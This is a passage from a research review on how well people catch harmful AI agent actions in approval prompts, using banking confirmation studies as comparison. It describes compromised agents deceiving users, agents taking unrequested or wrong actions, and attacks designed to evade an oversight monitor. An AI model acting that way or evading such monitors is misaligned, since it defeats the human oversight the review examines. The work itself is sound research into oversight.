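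For agents, the best evidence is still Anthropic's experiment, in which 86% of testers approved a command chosen because it was clearly dangerous. Most approvers who were saving their attention for serious requests should have rejected it, unless they thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A better test would plant harmless imitations of mildly and severely harmful requests in developers' own projects. Developers who were saving their attention would catch the severe ones and miss many of the mild ones, while those who had stopped reading would miss both about equally often.

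## What do phone approvals of payments and logins show?

Banks were sending confirmation requests to customers' phones long before agents did. A customer enters a transfer on a computer, the bank sends the amount and the recipient's account number to the customer's phone, and the customer confirms. Several researchers have tampered with such transfers to see who notices. Their experiments are the closest available evidence on phone approvals of agent actions. One large difference is that the bank customer chose the recipient and usually has the correct account number on an invoice, while someone approving an agent's command often has nothing to check it against.

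### Altered account numbers

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that later studies use for comparison. Participants used a simulated online bank and confirmed each transfer by copying a code from a message, which also contained the account number the bank had received. In the simulated attack, malicious software on the computer changes the account number after the customer types it. The message then shows the attacker's account number, so a customer who compares it with the intended one can stop the payment.

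Each participant was supposed to make ten transfers, two of them altered. When one digit of the eight-digit account number had changed, 61% of participants confirmed the transfer, compared with 21% when five digits had changed.

The 79% is probably too high for everyday banking. Haupert (2019), in *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*, a German dissertation on mobile banking security, points out that the participants, mostly students, knew the experiment was about security. The one-digit change also came first, and 75 people reached it, while 53 reached the five-digit change. Careless participants may have been more likely to drop out, and those who caught the first change had good reason to check more carefully afterwards. Participants received the codes by email instead of text message, so the experiment measured how well people compare numbers more than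 how well they read messages on a phone.

In a later paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions*, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) argued that people's ability to check long strings is fundamentally limited. They expected international account numbers (IBANs) to make the task harder. A German IBAN, for example, has 22 characters.

### What the European rule guarantees

Since September 2019, European law has required *dynamic linking*. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the confirmation code must be specific to both. If someone changes either after the payer has confirmed, the code no longer matches the payment. Binding an approval to an agent's action similarly protects against changes made after approval.

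The rule doesn't help if malicious software replaces the account number before the order reaches the bank. The bank still complies with the rule when it displays the attacker's account and issues a code valid for it, and only the payer can notice the change. German banks make checking the details the customer's duty in their terms of use. Haupert quotes the Nuremberg savings bank's terms, which oblige customers to compare the displayed details with the intended ones and cancel if they differ.

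Convenience features can make the comparison less likely. When a confirmation code arrives by text message, Apple's software offers to fill it in automatically. Haupert notes that this suggestion shows the amount but not the payee, and a customer can finish the payment without opening the message.

### A hundred employees and two invoices

Haupert tested whether people compare the details when nobody has warned them about fraud. In March 2018, 100 employees of a mid-sized software company each paid two invoices on a simulated banking site. They thought they were there to judge how easy the confirmation methods were to use, and each worked alone in a room. The first payment went through normally. The second went as follows:

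1. The participant copied the recipient's IBAN and the amount from an invoice into a form on a PC.
2. An extension in the browser replaced the IBAN with one that differed in 16 of its 22 characters. The amount stayed the same.
3. The site asked for a confirmation code and, on the same page, displayed the transfer with the new IBAN.
4. The participant got the code by the method they used with their own bank, which was a text message, a phone app or a small card reader. This also displayed the new IBAN.
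5. The participant entered the code or broke off the payment.

Eighty-two people entered the code and reported nothing odd afterwards, a catch rate of 18%. The site recorded whether participants opened the invoice while they were confirming:

| Opened the invoice while confirming | Participants | Missed the swapped IBAN |
|---|---|---|
| Both payments | 11 | 2 |
| Only the second payment | 8 | 3 |
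| Only the first payment | 24 | 21 |
| Neither payment | 57 | 56 |

Of the 19 people who opened the invoice during the altered payment, 14 caught the swap, compared with 4 of the 81 who did not open it. Some of the 19 may have opened the invoice because the number already looked wrong, so opening it may not explain the whole difference. But participants who did not open it could rely only on their memory of a 22-character number.

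Of the 24 people who opened the invoice only for the first payment, 21 missed the swap, yet only two of those 21 said they had skipped the check. The others had apparently compared the number on their phone or card reader with the number on the PC, and the two matched because both came from the altered order. Haupert had displayed the transfer on the confirmation page to encourage this mistake, and found that most of the German banks in a spot check displayed it there too. An approver who compares an agent's description with its command runs the same risk.

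The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that page. The altered payment always came second and used the participant's familiar method, so people may have stopped consulting the invoice because the first payment had gone well.

Catch rates varied by method, from 4 of 48 people with text messages to 7 of 31 with card readers and 7 of 21 with phone apps. Participants had already chosen these methods for their own banking, so the difference may come from the people rather than the methods. There is no sign that small screens were the problem, since all three methods use small displays, an IBAN fits on any of them, and the invoice was available on a full-size monitor. People with IT jobs did a little better, with 17 of 74 catching the swap, compared with 1 of the 26 others.

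### Noticing and refusing

*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Paulisch, Schmuntzsch and Rötting, 2017), a study by researchers in Berlin, reports that 71% of participants did not notice altered transfer details, or noticed only after the payment had gone through. It also reports that 65% had not compared the IBAN and 70% had not checked the amount. Haupert describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 25 participants, but reports that 50% skipped the IBAN check and 39% skipped the amount check. The share who skipped each check is therefore uncertain, though both accounts give the 71% figure.

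Participants blamed the length of the IBAN and time pressure. The card reader also distracted them, because it often failed to pick up the transfer from the screen. Getting it to work took their whole attention, and once it did, they wanted to finish quickly. An approver who has just restored an agent's connection might well behave the same way.

Some people who noticed the change still did not make a safe decision. Paulisch and colleagues report that people planned to cancel, log in again and re-enter the details, then trust the device if the wrong number appeared a second time. They call this reasoning dangerous. The equivalent with an agent would be to refuse an odd request and then allow it when the agent repeats it.

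In another of their scenarios, a message asked participants to send back a payment. Although 44% failed to recognise the attack, only 12% sent the money. Some refused because the recipient's details differed, and others because the wording didn't sound like a bank. Counting refusals alone would therefore overstate how many participants recognised the attack.

People are only moderately good at judging fraud, even when that is their only task. heise online's *Digital payment transactions* reports that Germany's consumer federation showed 1,035 internet users two genuine and two fraudulent payment situations in a November 2023 survey. In the fraudulent ones, 57% suspected fraud.

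### Reading the details aloud

Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, tried to make altered payment details easier to notice. Ten master's students made five transfers with each of two simulated confirmation devices, which appeared in a window on the computer. Both devices displayed the account number and amount, and one also read them aloud. In each set of five transfers, the bank had changed one digit of one account number. Seven students missed the change with the silent device and four with the speaking one. Everyone used the silent device first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

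A larger online version gave each person only one device. Participants spotted 12% of the changes with the silent device and 33% with the speaking one. Only 413 of the 2,249 submissions were usable, and many of those participants had probably accepted everything unread to get paid. Alhanahnah and Chadwick also excluded anyone who refused more than one of the five transfers, which removed the people most prone to false refusals. The comparison between the devices is therefore more informative than either percentage.

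| Experiment | Change | Told it was about security | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues | 1 of 8 digits | Yes | 39% |
| AlZomai and colleagues | 5 of 8 digits | Yes | 79% |
| Haupert | 16 of 22 characters | No | 18% |
| Paulisch and colleagues | IBAN and amount | Unknown | 29% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, students, display only | 1 digit | No | 30% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, students, display and speech | 1 digit | No | 60% |

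The catch rate was 79% for AlZomai's obvious change and 18% for Haupert's, although both altered similar proportions of the account number. The most likely reasons are that AlZomai's participants knew to look for security problems and that Haupert's page gave its participants the wrong number to compare with. People are unlikely to notice even an obvious change if they never compare the altered number with the correct one.

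### Typing the details again

Some German banks have customers type part of the transfer details, such as the account number, a second time into a card reader with its own keypad. The reader calculates the confirmation code from what they typed. If the bank received a different account number, the code doesn't match and the bank rejects the transfer. A typing error also stops the payment, but that does little harm, whereas a customer who reads a display carelessly can miss a changed account number and approve the transfer.

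This protects only people who type from the invoice. Someone who copies the account number from an infected computer's screen may enter the attacker's instead and produce a valid code for it. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, object to making people process the same information twice and propose that users enter the critical details on a trusted device from the start.

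Software could also make the comparison. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the phone photograph the transfer on the computer screen, convert the picture to text and compare it with the bank's message. In their trial, 49 of 60 photographs produced usable text. The phone would have caught both changes that their earlier participants missed, if the computer screen still showed the intended number. In Haupert's experiment, the confirmation page already showed the swapped number, so a photograph of that page would have matched the bank's message.

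### Login requests

A login request contains less to check than a payment. The main question is whether the person is trying to log in at that moment, which they know without reading anything, but the prompt's wording can obscure that question. *Banks vs. phishing*, a comment piece on heise online, criticises prompts that show only "2FA customer authentication". It suggests asking whether the customer wants to access their online banking, and adding the device and its location where necessary.

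With a plain approve button, a person who is busy or annoyed can let a stranger in with one tap. *Number matching* makes this harder by requiring the user to type a number from the login page into the app on their phone. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the account's owner doesn't know what to type. An attacker can get around this by giving the owner the number, for example over the phone or on a fake login page.

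The alternative is to rely on people to notice when something is missing, and they are bad at that. Some banks let each customer pick a picture that appears at every login, so that its absence would give away a fake site. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, Lee and Bauer removed the picture but left the password box working in an online experiment with 482 people, and 73% entered their password anyway. A user can't overlook a missing number in the same way, because approval requires it. The experiment tested website logins rather than phone approvals, but an agent's approver faces a similar problem when a preview leaves out the command or the folder.

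### When the screen can't show the transaction

All of these checks assume that the confirmation screen shows the real transaction. It may not when a banking app and its confirmation app run on the same phone. *PhotoTAN banking on mobile devices is not secure* (2016) describes a demonstration by a team at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in which the screen showed a payment of ten cents to the tax office while 13 euros went to a private account. The user never saw the real transaction, so careful reading would not have helped.

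Cryptocurrency owners approve a transaction by signing it with a secret key, often kept on a small separate device. For a simple transfer, the device can display the recipient and the amount. But many transactions are instructions to a program on the blockchain, and for these the device may display only raw data or a digital fingerprint of the transaction. Approving a transaction without being able to read it is called *blind signing*. The signer can check the fingerprint only by comparing it with one calculated from a copy of the intended transaction on another, trustworthy machine.

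In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer to the correct address, while the data sent for signing contained an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers' devices did not display this instruction in readable form. Requiring several signatures added little protection because every signer relied on the same false page.

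### From account numbers to commands

Some of an agent's requests resemble a bank transfer. The recipient of a message, the amount of a payment and the address of a server are short and have a fixed place in the preview, and the user knows beforehand what they should be. People can also check these fields against a list of things to refuse, as most students in the app experiment by Vance and colleagues did at first with the forbidden permissions.

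Near-matches are a greater concern with agents than with banks. Alhanahnah and Chadwick acknowledge that a thief is unlikely to control an account whose number differs from the intended one by a single digit. But agents encounter similar names for jobs, branches and file versions in ordinary work, and in one incident Anthropic logged, an agent picked the job with the closest name. Approvers may therefore catch such mistakes at a rate closer to the 30% to 39% for one-digit changes on a display than to the 79% for obvious changes.

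Someone approving a shell command usually has nothing like an invoice to check it against. The user asked for a result and never wrote down the correct command, so the approver has to work out what the agent's version does. For example, `rm -r ./tmp` deletes a folder inside the project, while `rm -r /tmp` deletes one that the whole computer shares. An approver who had the intended command could spot the missing dot by comparing characters, but without it they have to know what the dot means. Even a correct example would not settle whether another version is safe, because two commands that look entirely different can have the same effect.

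A free-text description is easier to read, but the approver still has no original to compare it with. They can judge whether it sounds like what they wanted, which is roughly what the participants in Berlin did with the request to return a payment.

Methods that don't require a visual comparison have the same limit. Typing the five-letter code that Claude Code sends with a chat approval request ties the answer to the right request, but an approver can copy the code without looking at the action. Requiring approvers to type the recipient's address from memory or their own notes would catch a wrong recipient, but requiring them to type out a shell command would not catch a wrong command, because the only copy they have to type from is the agent's.

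## How much scrutiny does a phone or chat approval amount to?

None of the experiments with agents measured phone or chat approvals separately, so any estimate has to rely on data from approvals on other screens and from code review. The bank experiments give no reason to lower the estimate just because a screen is small. However, using a phone or chat app does change how much of the action the preview shows and what else the approver is doing at the time.

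### Seconds and lines

Code reviewers do fairly well at 200 lines an hour, or 18 seconds a line. The middle of the range SmartBear advises is 400 lines an hour, or 9 seconds a line. The table applies both speeds to the time people spent on approval prompts.

| Experiment | Seconds per prompt | Lines at 200 an hour | Lines at 400 an hour | Catch rate when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 60% |
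| Yan, standing rules | 9.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Yan, model screens first | 12.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 16.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 45% |

The seconds and catch rates are measured, but the line counts are conversions. Yan's figures are averages over all prompts, including those for harmless actions. Hossain and colleagues' figure is the median for the plainest of the four approval screens they compared.

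A code reviewer would get through about half a line to two lines in the time a brief approval takes. A ten-line script takes 90 to 180 seconds to review, so an approver who answers after 8 seconds hasn't checked it.

The conversion doesn't work for requests in plain words. Yan's 18 requests, such as "Move an obvious promotional email to Trash", averaged about seven words. At an assumed four words a second, a request of that length takes less than two seconds to read, while a code reviewer spends at least four times as long on one line.

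Most of the time spent reviewing code goes into working out what a line does and how it could fail, rather than reading the characters. Yan did that work for the participants by describing each action accurately. An agent's description saves the approver the same effort, but it may be wrong.

More time per prompt didn't bring more catches either, as the rows for Yan's three designs show.

### Three factors

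For an approver to catch a harmful request, the harm has to be visible in the preview, the approver has to attend to it, and they have to recognise it and refuse. As a formula:

catch rate = *v* × *a* × *r*

Here *v* is the share of harmful requests whose harm is visible, *a* is the share of those requests that the approver attends to, and *r* is the share of the attended requests that the approver recognises and refuses. Because each share is taken only from the requests that passed the previous step, we can multiply the shares even if they influence one another.

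Approvers also refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a dislike of interruptions. If they do this at the false refusal rate *f*, the full catch rate is *var* + (1 − *var*)*f*. An *f* of 3% adds little to the catch rate for an obvious danger, but it can account for nearly all the catches when the harm is invisible.

Attention is the hardest factor to estimate, and self-reports give the more optimistic estimates. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, and 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type. These figures are shares of developers, not of approvals, and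 they exclude those who only occasionally approve without close review.

Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The review speeds above therefore show how long a careful check takes, but not how often even a careful reviewer does one when a prompt appears.

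Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may itself partly explain the gap, since people who approve carelessly are more likely to have an incident of their own to report.

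People's behaviour suggests a much lower value for attention. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the dangerous command was on the screen, so *v* was 1. If we assume that attentive testers would have refused it 80% to 100% of the time, the catch rate of 13.6% implies that 14% to 17% of testers were attentive. By the same calculation, about 20% were attentive early in a session and 5% or 6% after 50 prompts. By contrast, 79% of Yan's participants who approved every action refused to let the assistant post publicly about their travels, so attention must have been close to 80% or higher for that request.

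### Three requests worked through

| Request | Visible (*v*) | Attends (*a*) | Recognises and refuses (*r*) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient, low | 0.8, assumed | 0.05, inferred | 0.4, measured in banking | 2% |
| Wrong recipient, high | 1, assumed | 0.8, inferred | 0.8, measured in banking | 64% |
| Ten-line script, low | 0, only the file name shown | any | any | 0% |
| Ten-line script, high | 1, all lines shown | 0.5, assumed | 0.6, assumed | 30% |
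| Cumulative violation, low | 0, by definition | any | any | 0% |
| Cumulative violation, high | 0.2, measured for software | 0.8, inferred | 0.8, assumed | 13% |

**Wrong recipient.** The low case is a near-match, such as a colleague with a similar name, late in a long series of prompts. It also assumes that one chat message in five leaves out the recipient. The high case is an obviously wrong address in a prompt the approver is paying attention to. The low and high values for recognition are the rounded catch rates for one-digit and five-digit changes, respectively, in the early online banking experiment. Its participants expected a security test, so most were presumably paying attention. Some misses must still have been lapses of attention, which makes both values slightly too low.

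**Ten-line script.** If the prompt hides the script, as in the `python3 setup.py` example from Zhong and colleagues, the other two factors don't matter.

If the prompt shows all ten lines, attending means reading to the end. The assumed value of 0.5 is generous because it is based on the 47.7% of practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they read permission requests carefully, and most of those requests were presumably shorter than ten lines. The 0.6 for recognition is a guess, taken from the lower half of the range for what code reviewers find.

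Many approvers won't spend two or three minutes reading. In 8 to 16 seconds at review speed, they would get through 0.4 to 1.8 of the ten lines. If the harm is equally likely to be on any line, they have a 4% to 18% chance of reaching it, and the catch rate falls to between 3% and 11%.

Skimming for alarming words can do better than that. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access. On many systems, a command requesting that access begins with `sudo`, which takes only a moment to spot. In the online game about dangerous commands, a third of players refused a command whose malicious script was printed above the prompt, at roughly six seconds a decision. That is slightly above the high estimate, but the players only had to spot threats.

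To notice a **cumulative violation**, the approver would have to remember an earlier step or pick up an indirect clue. The high value for visibility comes from Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which detected 16 of 80 such violations without a running record of earlier steps.

### Checking the estimate against the experiments

The range for catching a wrong recipient is so wide that nearly any result would fit it, including the finding that 18% of employees noticed a swapped account number when nobody had warned them about fraud. Most of the width comes from attention, which is 16 times higher in the high case than in the low case. Recognition is twice as high, and visibility is 1.25 times as high.

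The estimate for cumulative violations looks too low. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 54 of 120 harmful requests with the conventional prompt. If the mix was the same as for the other screens, 80 of the 120 were cumulative violations and 40 were local. Even if participants refused all 40 local violations, they must also have refused at least 14 of the 80 cumulative ones, or 17.5%.

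Participants refused 8.3% of legitimate requests. Adding general refusals at that rate to the high estimate gives about 20%, so the model fits only if participants caught almost every local violation. If they missed a quarter of the local violations, they must have refused 30% of the cumulative ones. Perhaps the short descriptions of harmful requests sounded a little different from those of harmless requests. Raising *v* from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the high estimate from 13% to about 25%, which would account for the 30% with general refusals added.

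People who aren't expecting an attack do worse. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 303 participants in which people did ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed. The tasks weren't approval prompts, but as with cumulative violations, the cause of the harm lay outside the agent's final message.

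The largest gap is between Yan's 60% and Anthropic's 14%. The harm was on the screen in both experiments. Reading time can't explain the gap, because a dangerous command usually fits on one line and a programmer who looks at it needs only seconds to read it. In the model, the difference must come from attention or willingness to refuse. A tester who recognised the command but let it run because the test environment was disposable would lower *r*, not *a*. Anthropic doesn't report how long testers took or whether they noticed the command, so the attention values inferred from its experiment may partly reflect indifference.

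The number of lines is therefore a reasonable measure of how long code takes to check, once somebody decides to check it. A short request takes only a few seconds, and the catch rate depends mainly on how often the approver checks at all.

### A hundred requests a day

Suppose an approver gets 100 requests a day and spends 8 seconds on each, or about 13 minutes in total. If every request involved a ten-line script, reading all the lines carefully would take 5 hours at 200 lines an hour, or 2.5 hours at 400, and the agent would be waiting for much of that time.

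The figure of 100 is an assumption that falls within the "dozens or hundreds" of daily decisions Anthropic mentions. It is probably high for an average user. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed sampled records of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026, covering 775 million tool calls by more than 3.2 million users. That is about 240 calls per user, or 48 per working day, and many tool calls never need approval.

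The number of actions that need approval depends on the product. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have prompted the user in manual approval mode. At that rate, 240 calls a week would produce about 17 prompts. A user would need one or more agents taking nearly 1,400 actions a day to receive 100 prompts a day. The average also includes people who hardly use the agent, so some users could well receive that many, especially in products that ask more often.

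Full review is much more feasible at 17 prompts a week. Reading ten lines for each prompt at 200 lines an hour would take 51 minutes a week. A light user could find the time, but whether they would do it depends, again, on attention.

Approvers catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as requests increase, but the shape of the decline is unknown. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated an approver who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. These values are assumptions, and Turan describes a perfectly reliable fresh reviewer as optimistic. Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below the simulated floor. Turan notes that a human study is still needed to fit the curve. Anthropic's early and late rates can't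 show whether attention fades steadily or drops after the first few prompts.

### What one refusal is worth

With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false refusal rate *f*, the share of refusals that stop a harmful action is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At an assumed base rate of 1 harmful request in 1,000, an approver with the measured catch rate of 13.6% and a false refusal rate of 3% would make about 30 false refusals and 0.136 catches per 1,000 requests. About 1 refusal in 220 would therefore stop a harmful action. The 3% is the refusal rate for all Claude Code prompts, so using it here assumes that nearly all of those refusals were of legitimate requests.

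| Base rate, assumed | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Refusals per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | 3% | About 220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 6% | About 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 13.6% | 3% | About 23 |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 6% | About 11 |

The rows with 60% and 6% use the rates from Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action. They caught more than four times as much as Anthropic's testers, but their refusals would be only about twice as likely to be right, because they also refused more of the legitimate requests.

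At the first row's rates, someone answering 100 prompts a day would stop one harmful action about every 74 days. In that time, they would spend about 16 hours on approvals and let about six other harmful actions through. Their review also only slightly lowers the chance that an allowed request is harmful, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,120.

The base rate of harmful requests is unknown. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, an automated reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests that would have reached a person, or about 1 in 100. Some of those denials may have been mistakes, and the reviewer may have let other harmful requests through. The data also comes from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may be unusual. The snapshot is still a reason to take 1 in 100 seriously for products that ask only when an agent needs to act outside its sandbox, after it has already taken thousands of harmless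 actions without a prompt.

### Ranges by type of request

The next table separates approvals in a long series of prompts from occasional prompts that reach an approver who is ready to decide. It uses attention of 5% to 20% for the long series and 60% to 80% for the occasional prompts. For a script, the occasional column uses the range from a hurried glance to a full reading. General refusals would add about 3 percentage points in the long-series column and 6 to 8 in the occasional column, for harmful and legitimate requests alike.

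| Harmful request | Catch rate in a long series | Catch rate for an occasional prompt | Measurement that would narrow it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous command | 5–17%, measured | 50–80% | Whether people who approved it had noticed it |
| Unrequested purchase or post, in plain words | 5–17%, assumed equal to a command | 33–60%, measured | Catch rate after 50 or more prompts |
| Wrong recipient | 2–16% | 20–65% | Catch rates for near-matches and for obvious errors, on phones |
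| Ten-line script, shown in full | 0–12% | 3–30% | Response time compared with script length |
| Ten-line script, only the name shown | 0% | 0% | How often approvers open the script |
| Cumulative violation | 0–6% | 0–25% | Share of real cases with any clue in the preview |

The amount of scrutiny behind a phone or chat approval varies. Someone who stops to answer the only request of an afternoon is close to Yan's participants, while someone who clears a row of notifications during a meeting is probably closer to the testers late in a session. Both see less of the action if the chat message shows only the agent's description. If that description leaves out the address, even an attentive approver can't spot a wrong recipient.

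Planting harmless imitations of harmful requests would narrow the ranges most directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers receive materially incorrect proposals that the software blocks before they take effect. Anthropic ran the same kind of test once per tester. Repeating it with the same people over several weeks would show how much approvers differ.

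Planting test requests too often would distort the measured catch rate, though. If one request in 20 were a test, approvers would soon expect them, and the catch rate would apply to a workplace where one request in 20 is harmful. If one in 1,000 were a test, an approver who gets 100 prompts a day would see one about every ten days, so a company would need many approvers to measure the catch rate within a month.

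Response times are much easier to collect, because the software knows when each prompt appeared and when the person answered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether it rises when the agent's work becomes more complex. This method would work best for scripts. An 8-second approval of ten lines is good evidence that nobody checked them, but a seven-word request could be approved in that time either carefully or by reflex.

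## Which ways of presenting a request help people catch harmful ones?

The designer of an approval prompt can add facts that reveal a harm, or can make the approver look more closely at facts already on the screen. Either change may also lead people to refuse more legitimate requests. A format is therefore better only if it helps people catch more harmful requests than they would just by being more cautious.

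### The same kinds of request on four screens

Hossain and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They assigned 20 of their 80 volunteers to each of four approval screens. Each person decided whether to approve six harmful and six legitimate requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions.

The screens differed in how much they contained and how they arranged it:

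- Short description: a brief account of the action, as in a conventional prompt.
- Exact arguments: also the tool, file and recipient that the software would actually use.
- Instruction and log: also the user's original restriction, and a list of what the agent had done in time order.
- Linked consequence: the same facts as the log, rearranged. The restriction comes first, and a statement just above the buttons combines the pending action with the earlier steps that bear on it.

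In the invoice example, the approver learns from the statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor that file. Nothing on the screen labels this a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with "summary totals only" at the top.

| | Short description | Exact arguments | Instruction and log | Linked consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
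| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Catch rate | 45.0% | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| False refusal rate | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Self-rated workload | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
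| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Always reporting 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25. People with more information were right more often and had a better idea of when they were right.

Extra caution explains little of the improvement. If people with the short description had refused more requests at random until their false refusal rate reached 14.2%, their catch rate would have risen from 45% to less than 49%, far below the 75.8% for people with the linked consequence.

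The false refusals would still be a problem in ordinary use, where few requests are harmful. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful and approvers performed as they did in the experiment, those shown the linked consequence would stop about three more harmful actions per 1,000 requests than those shown the short description. They would also make about 58 more false refusals and spend nearly five more hours reading. With either screen, about one refusal in 19 would stop something harmful. The extra refusals and reading time are reasonable for a request that could expose customer data, but hardly for one that moves a calendar entry.

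### Why the last step remains uncertain

Only the comparison between the log screen and the linked-consequence screen isolates the effect of presentation, because both contain the same facts. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked-consequence screen lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 points, after adjusting for task type, task length, request order, and differences between people and scenarios. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the change in presentation may have helped a lot, had no effect, or done slight harm.

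The experiment was too small to narrow this down. The 20 people on one screen approved 39 harmful requests, and the 20 on the other approved 29. Even if every decision had been independent, chance could have moved the difference by about 11 points either way. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take nearly four times as many decisions. By the same rough calculation, the difference between any two neighbouring screens could be due to chance, but the 22.5-point difference between the short description and the log is unlikely to be.

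People probably decided faster with the rearranged screen than with the log, by about 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). The differences in comprehension and in approvals of legitimate and harmful requests could all be due to chance.

People were no better at catching harmful requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests on both screens. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed when data has passed through several files. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead, but did not test either.

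The experiment also can't show whether the log screen's gain came from the user's restriction or the agent's history, because the screen added both at once. The difference matters on a phone, where the restriction fits on one line but the history can fill several screens.

### When software has to write the consequence

The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequence. In a product, software would have to work out that consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor for doing this in a separate experiment without volunteers. Of 120 harmful requests, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Of 120 legitimate ones, it wrongly flagged 5 and returned "unknown" for 2.

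These errors would lower the catch rate. If approvers refuse 75.8% of harmful requests when the statement is right and 45% when the monitor has nothing useful to add, they would catch about 72% overall. If the missing statement reassures them and they refuse none of those requests, they would catch about 68%. Both figures assume the monitor does as well on the requests people saw as it did in its own test.

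The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but this fell to 60 when the attacks were designed to evade it and to 51 when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete. A wrong statement might mislead approvers more than no statement would. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to see whether approvers catch them.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Blocking every action the monitor flagged or marked "unknown" cut the attacked runs that ended in harm from 52 of 120 to 6 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the record was incomplete, however, blocking the "unknown" cases reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing, which would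 reserve approvers' time for the requests that software can't classify.

### Warnings about the agent

A warning can be given without knowing the particular consequence. Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning in their 303-person experiment with a compromised agent. Each person did three tasks and saw the same kind of warning throughout.

| Warning | Awareness of risk |
|---|---|
| Static: a notice at the start | 8.6% |
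| Persistent: an icon and reminder with every answer from the agent | 20.0% |
| Interrupting: a dialog at the suspicious output, which the person had to acknowledge | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues asked people afterwards whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as awareness, so these figures are not catch rates. Far fewer people could explain the problem. With the static notice, only 2.7% described the attack correctly. The figure for interruption may be too high, because seeing a warning dialog is itself a reason to answer "yes". Even so, three quarters of the answers in that group reported nothing unusual.

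The paper reports group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in its description of the design, but 183, 60 and 60 in its results. If the second set is right, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be due to chance. The static notice did clearly worse than the other two, and only about a quarter of the people who got it remembered seeing it.

Interruption helped most where people could check the agent's work easily:

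| Task | Aware with static notice | Aware with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer a question from a web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choose transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Review and answer email | 9.3% | 15% |

A person can see at a glance that a cover letter is poor, but they have to look up the fare elsewhere to discover that the agent has inflated a competitor's price. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and make the check easy. The percentages for interruption are probably based on about 20 people per task, so the contrast is more reliable than any single figure.

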